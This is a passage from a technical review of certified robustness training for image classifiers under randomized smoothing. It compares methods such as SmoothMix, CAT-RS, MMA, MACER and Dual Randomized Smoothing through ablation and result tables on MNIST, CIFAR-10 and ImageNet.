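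So the fixed ball often looks most restrictive for images whose measured radius can hardly grow. On MNIST, σ = 1.0 is the only setting where many images are certified beyond the ball and there is still plenty of room below the cap, and SmoothMix gains most at that setting.

On ImageNet, Jeong and colleagues cut the search to a single step of length 8.0 with one noise sample, to save computing time. Their results, in per cent except for the ACR, are:

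| Noise level | Training | ACR | Plain accuracy | Radius above 0.5 | Above 1.0 | Above 1.5 | Above 2.0 | Above 2.5 | Above 3.0 | Above 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 | SmoothAdv | 0.825 | 54 | 49 | 43 | 37 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 0.5 | SmoothMix | 0.846 | 55 | 50 | 43 | 38 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 1.0 | SmoothAdv | 1.040 | 40 | 37 | 34 | 30 | 27 | 25 | 20 | 15 |
| σ = 1.0 | SmoothMix | 1.047 | 40 | 37 | 34 | 30 | 26 | 24 | 20 | 17 |

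These differences are too small to mean much on a sample of 500 images. At σ = 1.0, the ACR differs by 0.007, or 3.5 in total over the 500 images, so a single image that went from misclassified to the sampling cap of 3.8 would account for the difference. At σ = 0.5, six such images would account for it.

The ImageNet runs also use a fixed ball. All of them use the one-step adversary, with a step of length 8.0. That is too long to keep the true label, so Jeong and colleagues project the point back to within 1.0 of the image. The network trains on this adversarial example at distance 1.0 with the original label, much as in SmoothAdv, and on mixed inputs up to 4.5 away in the same direction. Jeong and colleagues report no ImageNet run without the short-range example, so it is unknown how much the distant inputs contribute.

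### Varying the distance limit

The most direct test of the objection is an ablation, an experiment that changes one part of a method to see how much it matters. On MNIST at σ = 1.0, Jeong and colleagues added a projection to SmoothMix's search that kept x̃ within 2, 4, 6 or 8 of the image, and compared these runs with the usual one. They used η = 1 and no one-step adversary.

| Limit on the search | ACR | Plain accuracy | Radius above 1.0 | Above 1.5 | Above 2.0 | Above 2.5 |
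|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian training, no search | 1.620 | 96.4 | 79.9 | 59.6 | 32.6 | 10.8 |
| 2 | 1.723 | 96.1 | 81.2 | 63.7 | 39.8 | 16.6 |
| 4 | 1.751 | 95.9 | 81.0 | 64.3 | 41.4 | 19.8 |
| 6 | 1.778 | 95.6 | 80.8 | 64.4 | 42.8 | 22.9 |
| 8 | 1.788 | 95.5 | 80.5 | 64.2 | 43.2 | 24.1 |
| None | 1.789 | 95.5 | 80.7 | 64.1 | 43.1 | 24.1 |

The ACR rises with the limit, and most of the increases are far larger than the variation between repeated runs. Certified accuracy above 2.5 rises from 16.6% to 24.1%, while plain accuracy falls by only 0.6 points. Jeong and colleagues conclude that SmoothMix works best with no restriction.

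The last two rows can't support that conclusion, because they describe the same training procedure. The search takes eight steps of length 1.0, so it can never go farther than 8, and a limit of 8 has no effect. The difference of 0.001 between the two rows is variation between runs. The experiment does show that a limit of 8 works better than a limit of 2, 4 or 6. No run could search farther than 8, so the ACR might keep rising beyond that, level off or fall.

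Mixed inputs also stay inside these limits, because they lie at most halfway from the image to x̃. With limits of 2, 4, 6 and 8, the network therefore trains within 1, 2, 3 and 4 of the image.

Tightening the limit also changes the labels, which is a subtler problem. The label fades from the network's prediction at x to the uniform distribution at x̃, so it fades faster when x̃ is closer. The table below gives the label on a mixed input at distance 1.0 from an image that the network classifies with near certainty, assuming the search ends at the limit. The last column gives the highest average probability that a network fitting these labels exactly could assign to the correct class at the image itself, calculated in the same way as the 95% above.

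| Limit on the search | Farthest mixed input | Probability of the original class in the label at distance 1.0 | Highest probability at the image | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.55 | 74% | 1.723 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.78 | 88% | 1.751 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.85 | 93% | 1.778 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 0.89 | 95% | 1.788 |

With a limit of 2, the mixing loss trains the network to make low-confidence predictions only a short distance from x, and smoothing then lowers the confidence at x somewhat too. With a limit of 8, the labels near x are much more confident. The ACR could therefore rise with the limit even if the distant mixed inputs contributed nothing. One could separate the two explanations by keeping the limit at 8 and drawing the mixing ratio from a narrower range, such as 0 to 1/8, so that the mixed inputs stay within 1.0 of x but keep the more confident labels. Jeong and colleagues do not report this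 experiment.

SmoothAdv's result on the same task suggests that the labels are part of the explanation. With a ball of radius 1.0 and the original label, it reaches an ACR of 1.779. SmoothMix with a limit of 2 trains over the same distance with faded labels and reaches 1.723. It needs a limit of at least 6 to match SmoothAdv. The methods differ in other ways, including the weight they give to unperturbed images, so this comparison isn't decisive. But it does suggest that a short search with the original labels can work as well as a long search with fading ones.

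### What else affects the result

The precision of the search hardly affects the ACR. Jeong and colleagues kept the total length at 8 and split it into one, two, four or eight steps, and the ACR stayed between 1.785 and 1.790. A single step follows the gradient at the original image for the whole distance, with no check on whether the classifier becomes more or less wrong along the way. If SmoothMix depended on finding particular over-confident points, a single step should do noticeably worse. The method seems to need little more than a direction in which the classifier weakens and a suitable label for each distance along it. The ablations don't include a random direction, which would have been an informative comparison.

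The other settings have about as much effect as the distance limit does. Using four noise samples instead of one raises the ACR from 1.744 to 1.789, but using eight doesn't raise it further. Increasing the weight η from 1 to 4 raises the ACR from 1.789 to 1.820, but at η = 16 it is back down to 1.812. Over the whole range of η, plain accuracy falls from 95.5% to 92.9% and certified accuracy at radius 2.5 rises from 24.1% to 29.6%. The weight therefore works much like SmoothAdv's training radius, trading accuracy on difficult images for larger radii on easy ones.

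Jeong and colleagues also checked whether SmoothMix reduces over-confidence as intended. For CIFAR-10 networks at σ = 0.25, they ran a 50-step attack with a loose limit of 8 and measured how far along the straight line from each image to its adversarial example the prediction changed. The change tended to occur farther along the line after SmoothMix training than after Gaussian training. This confirms that the decision boundary moved away from the images in the direction of the attack. However, any training method that makes a classifier more robust should have a similar effect, and they did not run the same measurement on a SmoothAdv network.

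## Setting the robustness target separately for each input

SmoothMix still sets the same search limit for every image. Giving each image its own training radius answers the objection to a fixed ball more directly. Researchers first tried this on networks without smoothing and measured robustness by attacking them.

### Raising and lowering epsilon for each image

Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, argue that no single limit suits all of CIFAR-10. Changing pixel values by at most 8 steps out of 255 is enough to turn one of its birds into a deer, while one of its deer keeps its class under much larger changes. Their method stores a training radius εᵢ for each image and updates it once per epoch:

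1. Attack the image at a slightly larger radius, εᵢ + γ. If the network still answers correctly, aim for that radius.
2. Otherwise, attack at εᵢ, and keep that radius if the network answers correctly.
3. If both attacks succeed, aim for εᵢ − γ.
4. Move the stored radius part of the way to the chosen value and train on an adversarial example found within it. If the network gets the image wrong even without an attack, train on the original image instead.

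The table compares this with a fixed limit of 8 steps. Accuracy under attack is measured against 1,000 steps of projected gradient descent with the same limit, and all results are percentages.

| Dataset and network | Plain accuracy, fixed | Plain accuracy, adaptive | Under attack, fixed | Under attack, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 83.2 | 87.3 | 42.4 | 41.2 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 86.9 | 91.3 | 44.8 | 46.5 |
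| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 55.1 | 63.9 | 19.9 | 17.1 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 59.6 | 68.8 | 25.5 | 24.4 |

Adaptive limits raise plain accuracy by 4 to 9 points and change accuracy under attack by less than 3. A smaller fixed ball would also raise plain accuracy, but Balaji and colleagues trained networks with every fixed limit from 1 to 8 steps, and the adaptive networks achieved a better trade-off between plain accuracy and accuracy under attack. Their ImageNet comparison is weaker because its only fixed limit is 16 steps. The adaptive ResNet-50 gained 12 points of plain accuracy but lost 13 points under attacks of 16 steps, which is roughly what one would expect from a smaller fixed ball.

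The rule's weakness is that it lowers an image's radius whenever the network fails, whether the image is close to another class or the network hasn't learned it yet. An untrained network fails on almost everything, so the radii would shrink quickly at the start. Balaji and colleagues therefore begin with about ten epochs at a fixed radius. Skipping this warmup with the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 raised plain accuracy from 87.3% to 89.6% but lowered accuracy under attack from 41.2% to 38.1%. Evidently, the network could have learned to classify some images correctly under larger perturbations if their radii hadn't shrunk so early.

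### Training at the decision boundary

Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, make the distance to the decision boundary the objective itself. Let the margin d(x) be the distance from a correctly classified image to the nearest point that the network gets wrong. Max-margin adversarial training, or MMA, minimises

Σ max(0, d_max − d(x)) + β Σ L(x, y),

where the first sum runs over correctly classified images and the second over misclassified ones. L is the ordinary loss and β sets its weight. Once an image's margin reaches d_max, the image drops out of the first sum.

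The margin has no simple formula for a neural network, but Ding and colleagues prove that one can increase it by lowering the loss at the nearest misclassified point. To approximate that point, they run a gradient attack and then search along its direction for the point where the prediction changes. They train the network on this point with the original input's label. The search can reach well beyond the narrow band of distances that limited the closest-point attack in SmoothAdv's experiments.

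Their analysis also covers ordinary adversarial training with a fixed ε. If ε equals an image's margin, a training step that lowers the worst loss in the ball increases the margin. If ε is smaller, the step increases a lower bound on the margin, which agrees with the earlier finding that a small ball can improve images certified beyond it. If ε is larger, the step increases only an upper bound, and the margin may shrink. So the theory gives more reason to worry about images for which the ball is too large than about those that motivated SmoothMix.

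Ding and colleagues saw this when they tracked the L2 margins of 500 CIFAR-10 training images. After training with a fixed ball of radius 2.5, 37.8% of the margins were below 0.05, compared with 20.4% after MMA training with d_max = 3.0. Training with the fixed ball also pushed some margins beyond 2.5, so it did not stop the easy images from improving.

However, MMA's accuracy under attack turned out to be lower than reported. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which combines two gradient attacks that use different losses, an attack that looks for the closest misclassified point, and a random search that uses no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (Fakorede, Atsague and Tian,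 2024) later repeated the comparison with networks of the same design. All results are percentages on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8 steps.

| Comparison | Training | Plain accuracy | Under earlier attacks | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croce and Hein | Fixed ball | 87.1 | 47.0 | 44.0 |
| Croce and Hein | MMA | 84.4 | 47.2 | 41.4 |
| Fakorede and colleagues | Fixed ball | 86.2 | 56.1 | 51.9 |
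| Fakorede and colleagues | MMA | 86.3 | 57.1 | 44.5 |

In both comparisons, MMA is slightly ahead under the weaker attacks and clearly behind under AutoAttack. Most of the drop comes from changing the attack's loss. The MMA network tested by Croce and Hein kept 50.1% accuracy against an attack using the usual cross-entropy loss, but only 41.7% against one using a loss based on differences between class scores. For the network trained with a fixed ball, the two results were within half a percentage point of each other. These MMA results contradict the claim by Hardy, Yetukuri and Liu (2023), in *Adaptive Adversarial Training Does Not Increase Recourse Costs*, that adaptive methods had so far always improved the trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

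Certificates don't depend on the strength of an attack, so MMA's failure says less about whether adaptive radii would help a smoothed classifier.

### Larger radii for confident predictions

Fakorede and colleagues also proposed a cheaper way to choose the radius, which needs no search. Let m be the probability the network gives the correct class minus the highest probability it gives any other class. The training radius is

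εᵢ = 8 × exp(α m),

in steps out of 255. With α = 0.58, their value for ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10, an image that the network classifies with near certainty gets a radius of 14.3. An image exactly between two classes gets 8, and one that the network gets confidently wrong gets 4.5. This raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 51.9% to 54.2%, and plain accuracy from 86.2% to 86.8%.

A second version measures confidence by how far the other classes' probabilities are from that of the correct class. It never sets a radius below 8, yet reaches 54.1% under AutoAttack. This supports the position in SmoothMix, since the gain doesn't seem to require smaller balls for difficult images.

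The comparison does not isolate the effect of choosing a radius for each image, though. Both versions use a fixed radius of 4 for the first 80 of 110 epochs, then a radius above 8 for every correctly classified image. Some of the gain over a constant radius of 8 may come from the smaller initial radius or the larger average radius.

### Training at the certified radius

All these methods estimate an image's robustness from an attack or from the network's confidence on the clean image, and neither proves that the image is robust. *Adaptive Certified Training* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2023) instead uses a radius within which the network's prediction is proven not to change. Its method, ACERT, works on ordinary, unsmoothed networks and limits the change in each pixel value.

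When every pixel value may change by up to ε, interval arithmetic gives the range of possible values for each unit, layer by layer, up to the class scores. If the lowest possible score of the correct class exceeds the highest possible score of every other class, no such change can alter the predicted class. The ranges widen as ε grows, so a standard root-finding algorithm can locate the radius at which the guarantee fails, usually in two to four iterations. ACERT computes the loss from the worst-case scores at that radius. Lowering this loss increases the certified radius, for much the same reason that training at the boundary increases the margin in MMA.

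On CIFAR-10, with radii capped at 8.8 steps, ACERT reached 62.2% plain accuracy and an average certified radius of 41.8% of the cap. FastIBP, a similar method with one radius for all images, reached 48.9% and 41.2%. But FastIBP reached 62.8% and 40.7% when Nurlanov and colleagues gave the ordinary loss 80% of the weight, so tuning the loss weights brings most of the benefit at that accuracy. Adaptive radii helped more when both methods were set to a plain accuracy of 75%. ACERT's average certified radius was then 18% of the cap, and FastIBP's was 9%.

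ACERT still needs a single cap on the radius for all images, which it raises gradually early in training. Without the gradual rise, plain accuracy fell from 62.2% to 52.7%. Nurlanov and colleagues suggest that training at the full certified radius of the most robust images constrains the network too much early in training.

### CAT-RS

In a smoothed classifier, the certified radius follows from the confidence, so a training method can estimate an image's robustness by counting the classifier's votes on noisy copies of it. Jeong, Kim and Shin use this in CAT-RS (confidence-aware training for randomized smoothing). CAT-RS uses the confidence to decide which noisy copies to train on and whether to attack them, rather than to vary the radius.

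For each training image, it works as follows:

1. Make M noisy copies, normally four, and let p̂ be the share that the network classifies correctly.
2. Draw a number K from the binomial distribution with M trials and success probability p̂. This is like tossing a coin M times, with a probability p̂ of heads, and counting the heads.
3. Compute the ordinary loss on each copy, add up the K smallest losses and divide by M. This is the bottom-K loss. If K is 0, use the single smallest loss.
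4. If K equals M, also attack every noisy copy within an L2 distance ε of where it started, and take the highest of the M resulting losses. This is the worst-case loss.
5. Add the two losses, with a weight λ on the worst-case loss.

The bottom-K loss is for images with low confidence. If the network misclassifies half the noisy copies of an image, some of them may be too corrupted to classify, and forcing the network to fit them could harm its performance on other images. On average, K equals the number of copies the network already classifies correctly, so training mostly maintains the current confidence rather than raising it. The loss always includes at least one copy, so the network can start learning an image even if it misclassifies every copy.

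High-confidence images have the opposite problem, because random noise rarely produces a mistake to learn from. At a confidence of 0.9999, four noisy copies per epoch over 150 epochs would produce 0.06 mistakes on average. The attack in step 4 therefore searches for noise that makes the copies harder to classify. It takes four gradient steps with a fixed ε of 1.0 on CIFAR-10, then rescales the altered noise to its original mean and standard deviation.

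The worst-case loss compares the network's probabilities with a soft target instead of the original label. Jeong, Kim and Shin obtain this target by training another network on noisy images with σ = 0.25 and recording how it classifies 10,000 noisy copies of each training image. If it classifies 97% of the copies as "cat", the target gives "cat" a probability of 0.97. Unlike SmoothMix's labels, the target does not change with distance from the original image.

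Here is how often the worst-case loss applies with M = 4, and the certified radius at σ = 0.5.

| Confidence | Certified radius | All four copies correct | Worst-case loss applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 6% | 17% |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 66% | 75% |
| 0.99 | 1.16 | 96% | 97% |

The last two columns differ because K is random. If three of the four copies are correct, p̂ is 0.75, and K is still 4 with probability 0.75⁴, or 32%.

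For the image with a confidence of 0.5, suppose two copies are correct and the four losses are 0.2, 0.4, 1.1 and 2.3. Gaussian training would use the average loss, 1.0. If K is 2, the bottom-K loss is (0.2 + 0.4)/4 = 0.15, and the two misclassified copies don't affect it. For the image with a confidence of 0.99, all four copies are usually correct, so K is 4. The bottom-K loss then equals the Gaussian training loss, and most of the training signal comes from the attack.

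### Finding mistakes inside a certified region

That attack can find real mistakes even when the image's certified radius is larger than ε, because CAT-RS shifts each noisy copy separately. The certificate limits how often the base network can be wrong only when all the copies get the same shift, as in SmoothAdv. For example, at σ = 0.5 and a confidence of 0.99, no shared shift of up to 1.0 can make the base network wrong on more than 37% of the noise.

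For separate shifts, 37% is a minimum instead of a maximum. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a standard result about the normal distribution, implies that at least a share

1 − Φ((R − ε)/σ)

of the noisy copies lie within ε of a point that the base network gets wrong, where R is the image's certified radius. With four copies, the chance that at least one of them is this close to a mistake is therefore 84% or more. For an image with a confidence of 0.9999 and a certified radius of 1.86, it is at least 16%. A four-step attack may miss some of these mistakes, but it doesn't need to leave the ball to reach them.

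SmoothAdv performs nearly the same search as CAT-RS when it uses a single noise sample, and with a large ball that setting greatly reduced SmoothAdv's plain accuracy. But CAT-RS uses this stronger attack mainly on images that can withstand it.

### Results against SmoothAdv and SmoothMix

The table gives the ACR. Fashion-MNIST is a collection of 70,000 small greyscale images of clothing in ten categories.

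| Dataset and noise level | SmoothAdv | SmoothMix | CAT-RS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25 | 0.544 | 0.553 | 0.562 |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.5 | 0.684 | 0.737 | 0.757 |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 1.0 | 0.790 | 0.773 | 0.815 |
| MNIST, σ = 1.0 | 1.779 | 1.820 | 1.831 |
| Fashion-MNIST, σ = 0.5 | 1.255 | 1.237 | 1.274 |
| Fashion-MNIST, σ = 1.0 | 1.538 | 1.534 | 1.607 |
| ImageNet, σ = 1.0 | 1.040 | 1.047 | 1.071 |

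CAT-RS has the highest ACR in every row. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, it certifies more images than SmoothMix at every radius, by 0.5 to 1.4 points, although SmoothMix's search can go four times as far. The lead is unlikely to be due to chance, since over five training runs, measured on 2,000 test images, the ACR was 0.753 for CAT-RS and 0.736 for SmoothMix, with standard deviations of 0.003 and 0.006.

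Part of that lead may come from CAT-RS using four noise samples on CIFAR-10 while SmoothMix uses two. At σ = 0.25, giving SmoothMix four samples raised its ACR from 0.553 to 0.558, which closed about half the gap. It also made SmoothMix slower to train than CAT-RS, at 33 hours compared with 25.

The SmoothAdv result at σ = 1.0, where SmoothMix seemed to gain most on CIFAR-10, matters more for the objection to the fixed ball. Jeong, Kim and Shin used a network trained with ε = 2.0 and two noise samples instead of the ε = 1.0 network from the SmoothMix comparison. With this larger fixed ball, SmoothAdv reached 0.790 and beat SmoothMix, although their paper still calls SmoothMix the previous best.

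The Fashion-MNIST results also count against the objection. SmoothAdv with ε = 1.0 certifies 67% of the test images beyond its ball at σ = 0.5 and 61% at σ = 1.0, so training on more distant examples should help a lot. Yet SmoothMix has a slightly lower ACR than SmoothAdv at both noise levels. Tuning might have helped SmoothMix, whose settings came from MNIST, but SmoothAdv's settings also came from MNIST.

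On MNIST, the ranking of CAT-RS and SmoothMix depends on their weights. Jeong, Kim and Shin varied λ in CAT-RS and the mixing weight η in SmoothMix at σ = 1.0. When both methods have a plain accuracy of 94.9%, the ACR is 1.808 for CAT-RS and 1.810 for SmoothMix. At about 94%, it is 1.819 for CAT-RS and 1.820 for SmoothMix. So even on the dataset where the ball looked most restrictive, CAT-RS, which searches within 1.0 of each noisy copy, has about the same ACR as SmoothMix, which can search up to 8.0 from the image.

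On ImageNet, CAT-RS improves on SmoothAdv and SmoothMix mostly in plain accuracy, which is 44%, 4 points above both and the same as after Gaussian training. From radius 0.5 upwards, its certified accuracy is within a point of the better of the two. One would hope for this pattern from a method that spares difficult images, although the sample has only 500 images. Jeong, Kim and Shin also changed the size of the ball during this experiment, doubling ε to 2.0 for the last 10 of 90 epochs.

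### Distance, selection or a stronger attack

Jeong, Kim and Shin removed parts of CAT-RS in turn, using a smaller network (ResNet-20) and 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images at σ = 0.5. All columns except ACR are percentages.

| Losses used | ACR | Plain accuracy | Radius above 1.0 | Above 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian training | 0.523 | 66.2 | 21.3 | 3.7 |
| Bottom-K only | 0.508 | 67.0 | 20.4 | 3.6 |
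| Worst-case only, all images | 0.685 | 55.2 | 34.8 | 20.7 |
| Gaussian and worst-case, all images | 0.694 | 62.4 | 34.4 | 17.6 |
| Bottom-K and worst-case, all images | 0.706 | 59.7 | 35.5 | 18.5 |
| CAT-RS (worst-case only if K = M) | 0.710 | 57.7 | 36.2 | 20.6 |

Adding the worst-case loss for every image raises the ACR by 0.171. Replacing Gaussian training with the bottom-K loss adds 0.012, and restricting the worst-case loss to images with K = M adds another 0.004, which could be chance because each result comes from a single run. Together, the two forms of selection also lower plain accuracy by almost 5 points, although they are meant to protect difficult images.

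Lowering the weight λ can recover some of that accuracy in exchange for robustness. With λ halved to 0.5, CAT-RS has a plain accuracy of 60.9% and an ACR of 0.692, compared with 62.4% and 0.694 for the version that attacks every image. On this small network, then, choosing inputs by confidence does not clearly improve the trade-off. Choosing them this way may matter more on ImageNet, where confidence probably varies more between images, but there is no ablation to test this.

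The design of the attack matters at least as much. Averaging the losses of the attacked copies instead of taking the highest lowers the ACR from 0.710 to 0.694, and using the original label instead of the soft target lowers it to 0.701. Much of CAT-RS's lead over SmoothAdv may therefore come from attacking each copy separately and training on the worst result. This training method makes a ball of radius 1.0 more demanding than it is in SmoothAdv.

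Greater distance is not necessary for the gains that SmoothMix achieved, but it might still improve CAT-RS. The ablations vary λ and M but keep ε at 1.0. A direct test would train CAT-RS at σ = 1.0 with balls of radius 1.0 and 2.0, applying each ball to all images in some runs and only to images that the classifier already certifies beyond 1.0 in others. The labels, noise samples and attack steps would have to stay the same. Each combination would need several values of λ to show the full trade-off between plain accuracy and large certified radii.

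Four noisy copies of an image are too few to tell whether its certified radius exceeds 1.0, which at this noise level requires a confidence above 0.84. A running count of votes from earlier epochs would be more reliable. The test would also need a control that applies the worst-case loss to the same number of randomly chosen images, because any selection reduces the total weight of that loss.

If the fixed ball is too restrictive, using the larger ball for only the selected images should raise certified accuracy at large radii with little loss of plain accuracy. If selection itself helps, the selected images should do better than the random ones even with the smaller ball.

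## Larger certified radii without adversarial training

The size of the search ball matters less if a smoothed classifier can reach large certified radii without searching for adversarial examples. Three training losses from 2020 don't use ε. Later researchers varied the noise level between images, cleaned the noisy copies before classifying them, or avoided making noisy copies.

### Training losses with no epsilon

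MACER, by Zhai and colleagues, puts the certified radius itself into the loss. Let p_y be the soft-smoothed classifier's probability for the correct class, and p_B its highest probability for any other class. The loss is

−log p_y + λ (σ/2) max( 0, γ − [Φ⁻¹(p_y) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)] ).

The first term is for accuracy. The second increases the certified radius and applies only to images that the classifier already gets right. In the second term, MACER multiplies the network's raw scores by 16 before converting them to probabilities, which brings the probabilities closer to votes.

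The maximum with zero is a hinge, which works like the margin limit in MMA training. Without it, a few images that the classifier is nearly certain about would dominate training, because the slope of Φ⁻¹ is 2.5 at a probability of 0.5, 37 at 0.99 and about 2,500 at 0.9999. Zhai and colleagues set γ to 8, so the hinge term becomes zero for an image once its radius reaches 4σ. Sampling can certify a radius of at most 3.8σ, so the hinge loses almost no certifiable radius.

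MACER computes 16 gradients per CIFAR-10 image, one for each noisy copy, compared with 88 for SmoothAdv with ten steps and eight samples. At σ = 1.0, MACER's average certified radius was well above that of SmoothAdv with ε = 1.0, though SmoothAdv with ε = 2.0 later achieved a larger one.

ADRE (adaptive radius enhancing) comes from Feng, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized Training and Tight Certification for Randomized Smoothed Classifier with Provable Robustness*. It penalises the most likely wrong class:

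average over δ of ( −log F_y(x + δ) ) + λ log p_B.

p_B is the probability of the most likely incorrect class, so lowering it widens the margin when the classifier is right and helps correct the mistake when it is wrong. ADRE has no hinge, so easy images never drop out of the loss. Cutting p_B from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers the loss by 2.3λ, and so does cutting it from 0.01 to 0.001.

Feng and colleagues also tried maximising the radius of the top predicted class, whether or not it was correct. Training was unstable, because a network can increase this radius by becoming more confident in wrong predictions. MACER avoids this by leaving misclassified images out of its radius term.

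ADRE used eight noisy copies on CIFAR-10 and one on ImageNet, where it added little computation to Gaussian training. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, the best setting raised certified accuracy from 23% to 30% at radius 1.0 and from 9% to 17% at radius 1.5, while plain accuracy rose from 65% to 67%.

The third loss, Consistency regularization, adds two terms to the Gaussian training loss:

λ × average over δ of KL( F̂(x) ‖ F(x + δ) ) + η H( F̂(x) ).

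F̂(x) is the average prediction over the noise. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. H is the entropy, which is highest when all classes are equally likely.

Suppose the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on one noisy copy and 0.4 on another, with the rest going to a single wrong class. The average is 0.65, but the second vote is wrong, and the first term is 0.18λ. If both copies got 0.65, both votes would be right and the first term would be zero. It would also be zero if the network always gave every class the same probability, which the entropy term discourages.

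Consistency needs only two noisy copies per image. The table shows each method's best certified accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 across all networks trained with it. Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025) compiled the figures for MACER and Consistency in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*.

| Radius | SmoothAdv | ADRE | MACER | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 73 | 68 | 71 | 69 |
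| 0.5 | 58 | 50 | 59 | 58 |
| 0.75 | 48 | 38 | 47 | 49 |
| 1.0 | 38 | 30 | 39 | 38 |
| 1.5 | 29 | 17 | 29 | 30 |
| 2.0 | 18 | 12 | 19 | 20 |
| 2.25 | 16 | 9 | 17 | 17 |

MACER and Consistency match SmoothAdv at every radius from 0.5 upwards, although Salman and colleagues had hundreds of networks to choose from, with training radii up to 2.0. On ImageNet, MACER is within 2 points of SmoothAdv from radius 0.5 to 3.0. So on these two datasets, training doesn't need a search or a well-chosen perturbation ball to reach the same radii as SmoothAdv.

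The MNIST results are less favourable to methods without adversarial training. At σ = 1.0, where the fixed ball looked most restrictive, SmoothAdv with ε = 1.0 has an ACR of 1.779. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) lists 1.740 for Consistency, which does no adversarial search. SmoothAdv did better even though its search was confined to a ball too small for most digits.

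None of the three losses uses a perturbation ball. The nearest equivalent is MACER's γ, which is also the same for every image, but it limits the certified radius that training aims for, not how far the training points can be from the original images. Feng and colleagues combined ADRE with an adversarial search inside a ball of radius ε around each image. They report that this improved on SmoothAdv, so the two approaches can complement each other.

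They also obtained larger radii without retraining, by estimating the runner-up class's probability separately and using the general radius formula. At σ = 1.0, a confidence of 0.6 normally certifies a radius of 0.25, but the radius rises to 0.55 if the runner-up's probability is 0.2. The gain is largest where several wrong classes share the remaining votes, which is more common at high noise levels.

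### Why the noise level can't vary freely

Using the same noise level σ for every image is restrictive, much like using a single training radius. A clear image could tolerate more noise, allowing a larger certified radius, while a difficult one needs less noise to be classified correctly. But the certificate compares the votes at an image with the votes at a nearby point under the same noise, so the comparison is invalid if σ differs between the two.

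Noise in many dimensions has a nearly constant length. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.5 has a length of about 27.7, with a standard deviation of only 0.35. At σ = 0.55 the length is about 30.5. Suppose a base classifier returns "cat" on every point within 29 of the image and "dog" on every point beyond. At σ = 0.5 it returns "cat" on more than 99.9% of noisy copies of the image, which would normally certify a radius of more than 1.5. But if a neighbouring point uses σ = 0.55, the classifier returns "dog" on nearly all of its noisy copies, however close the two points are.

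A certificate that assumes nothing about the base classifier has to cover this case, even though no real network looks like it. The problem gets worse as images get larger. On a 224 by 224 colour image, a 1% difference in σ is enough for a similar construction, with confidences of about 0.997.

Jeong and colleagues prove a general version in an appendix to the SmoothMix paper. When σ differs between two points, the confidence guaranteed at the second point shrinks in proportion to 1/d, where d is the number of pixel values. Chebyshev's inequality gives such a rate. It says that a random quantity lies k or more standard deviations from its mean with probability at most 1/k². The squared length of the noise has a mean of σ²d and a standard deviation of σ²√(2d). For two fixed noise levels, the gap between the means grows like d and the standard deviation like √d, so the gap measured in standard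 deviations, k, grows like √d. The chance that the noise at the second point has a length typical of the first is therefore at most a constant divided by d.

The SmoothMix paper concluded that adjusting the noise level σ for each input to control its robustness would eventually fail in high dimensions, and offered SmoothMix as an alternative. That conclusion holds when σ can change anywhere, but leaves open whether the approach could work with a σ that provably stays constant near each image.

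### Certifying the choice of noise level

In December 2025, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, took up that possibility. They prove that if σ is constant within a distance R_σ of an image, the usual certificate holds up to that distance. Farther away, σ can change in any way. Earlier methods kept σ constant by storing regions and their noise levels at test time, so a prediction could depend on which images the classifier had seen before. Sun and colleagues use a second smoothed classifier instead:

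1. A noise estimator, itself smoothed at a fixed σ of 1.0, votes on whether to use a noise level of 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0. Its confidence gives R_σ, the distance within which this choice cannot change.
2. An image classifier, smoothed at the chosen level, votes on the class. Its confidence gives the usual certified radius, R_c.
3. The final certified radius is the smaller of R_σ and R_c.

Suppose the estimator chooses σ = 0.5 with a confidence of 0.8, and the classifier then has a confidence of 0.99. R_σ is 0.84 and R_c is 1.16, so the image's certified radius is 0.84, the smaller of the two. Each vote might overstate its radius by chance, so the method splits the allowed error probability of 0.001 between them. This split barely reduces the radius, which falls from 2.290 to 2.288 at σ = 1.0 and an estimated confidence of 0.99.

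To train the estimator, Sun and colleagues first measure the radius each training image would get at each of three noise levels, using 100 noisy copies. They turn the radii into a soft label by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. An image with radii of 0, 1.6 and 0 gets a label of 0.14, 0.71 and 0.14, so a wrong choice incurs a large loss. One with radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 gets 0.32, 0.36 and 0.32. They add the Consistency loss to enlarge R_σ, choosing it because it is the fastest of the competitive training methods. Finally, they fine-tune the image classifier at the noise levels the estimator selects.

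The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent. In every row, a diffusion model (a network trained to remove noise) cleans each noisy copy before classification. Multiscale is an earlier method that tries the noise levels in turn and keeps the largest that yields a certificate.

| Noise level | Plain accuracy | Radius above 0.5 | Above 0.75 | Above 1.25 | Above 1.75 | Above 2.0 | Above 2.5 |
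|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 86.6 | 57.0 | 35.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 73.5 | 49.5 | 38.2 | 19.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 48.0 | 32.2 | 25.2 | 14.5 | 7.3 | 4.9 | 2.2 |
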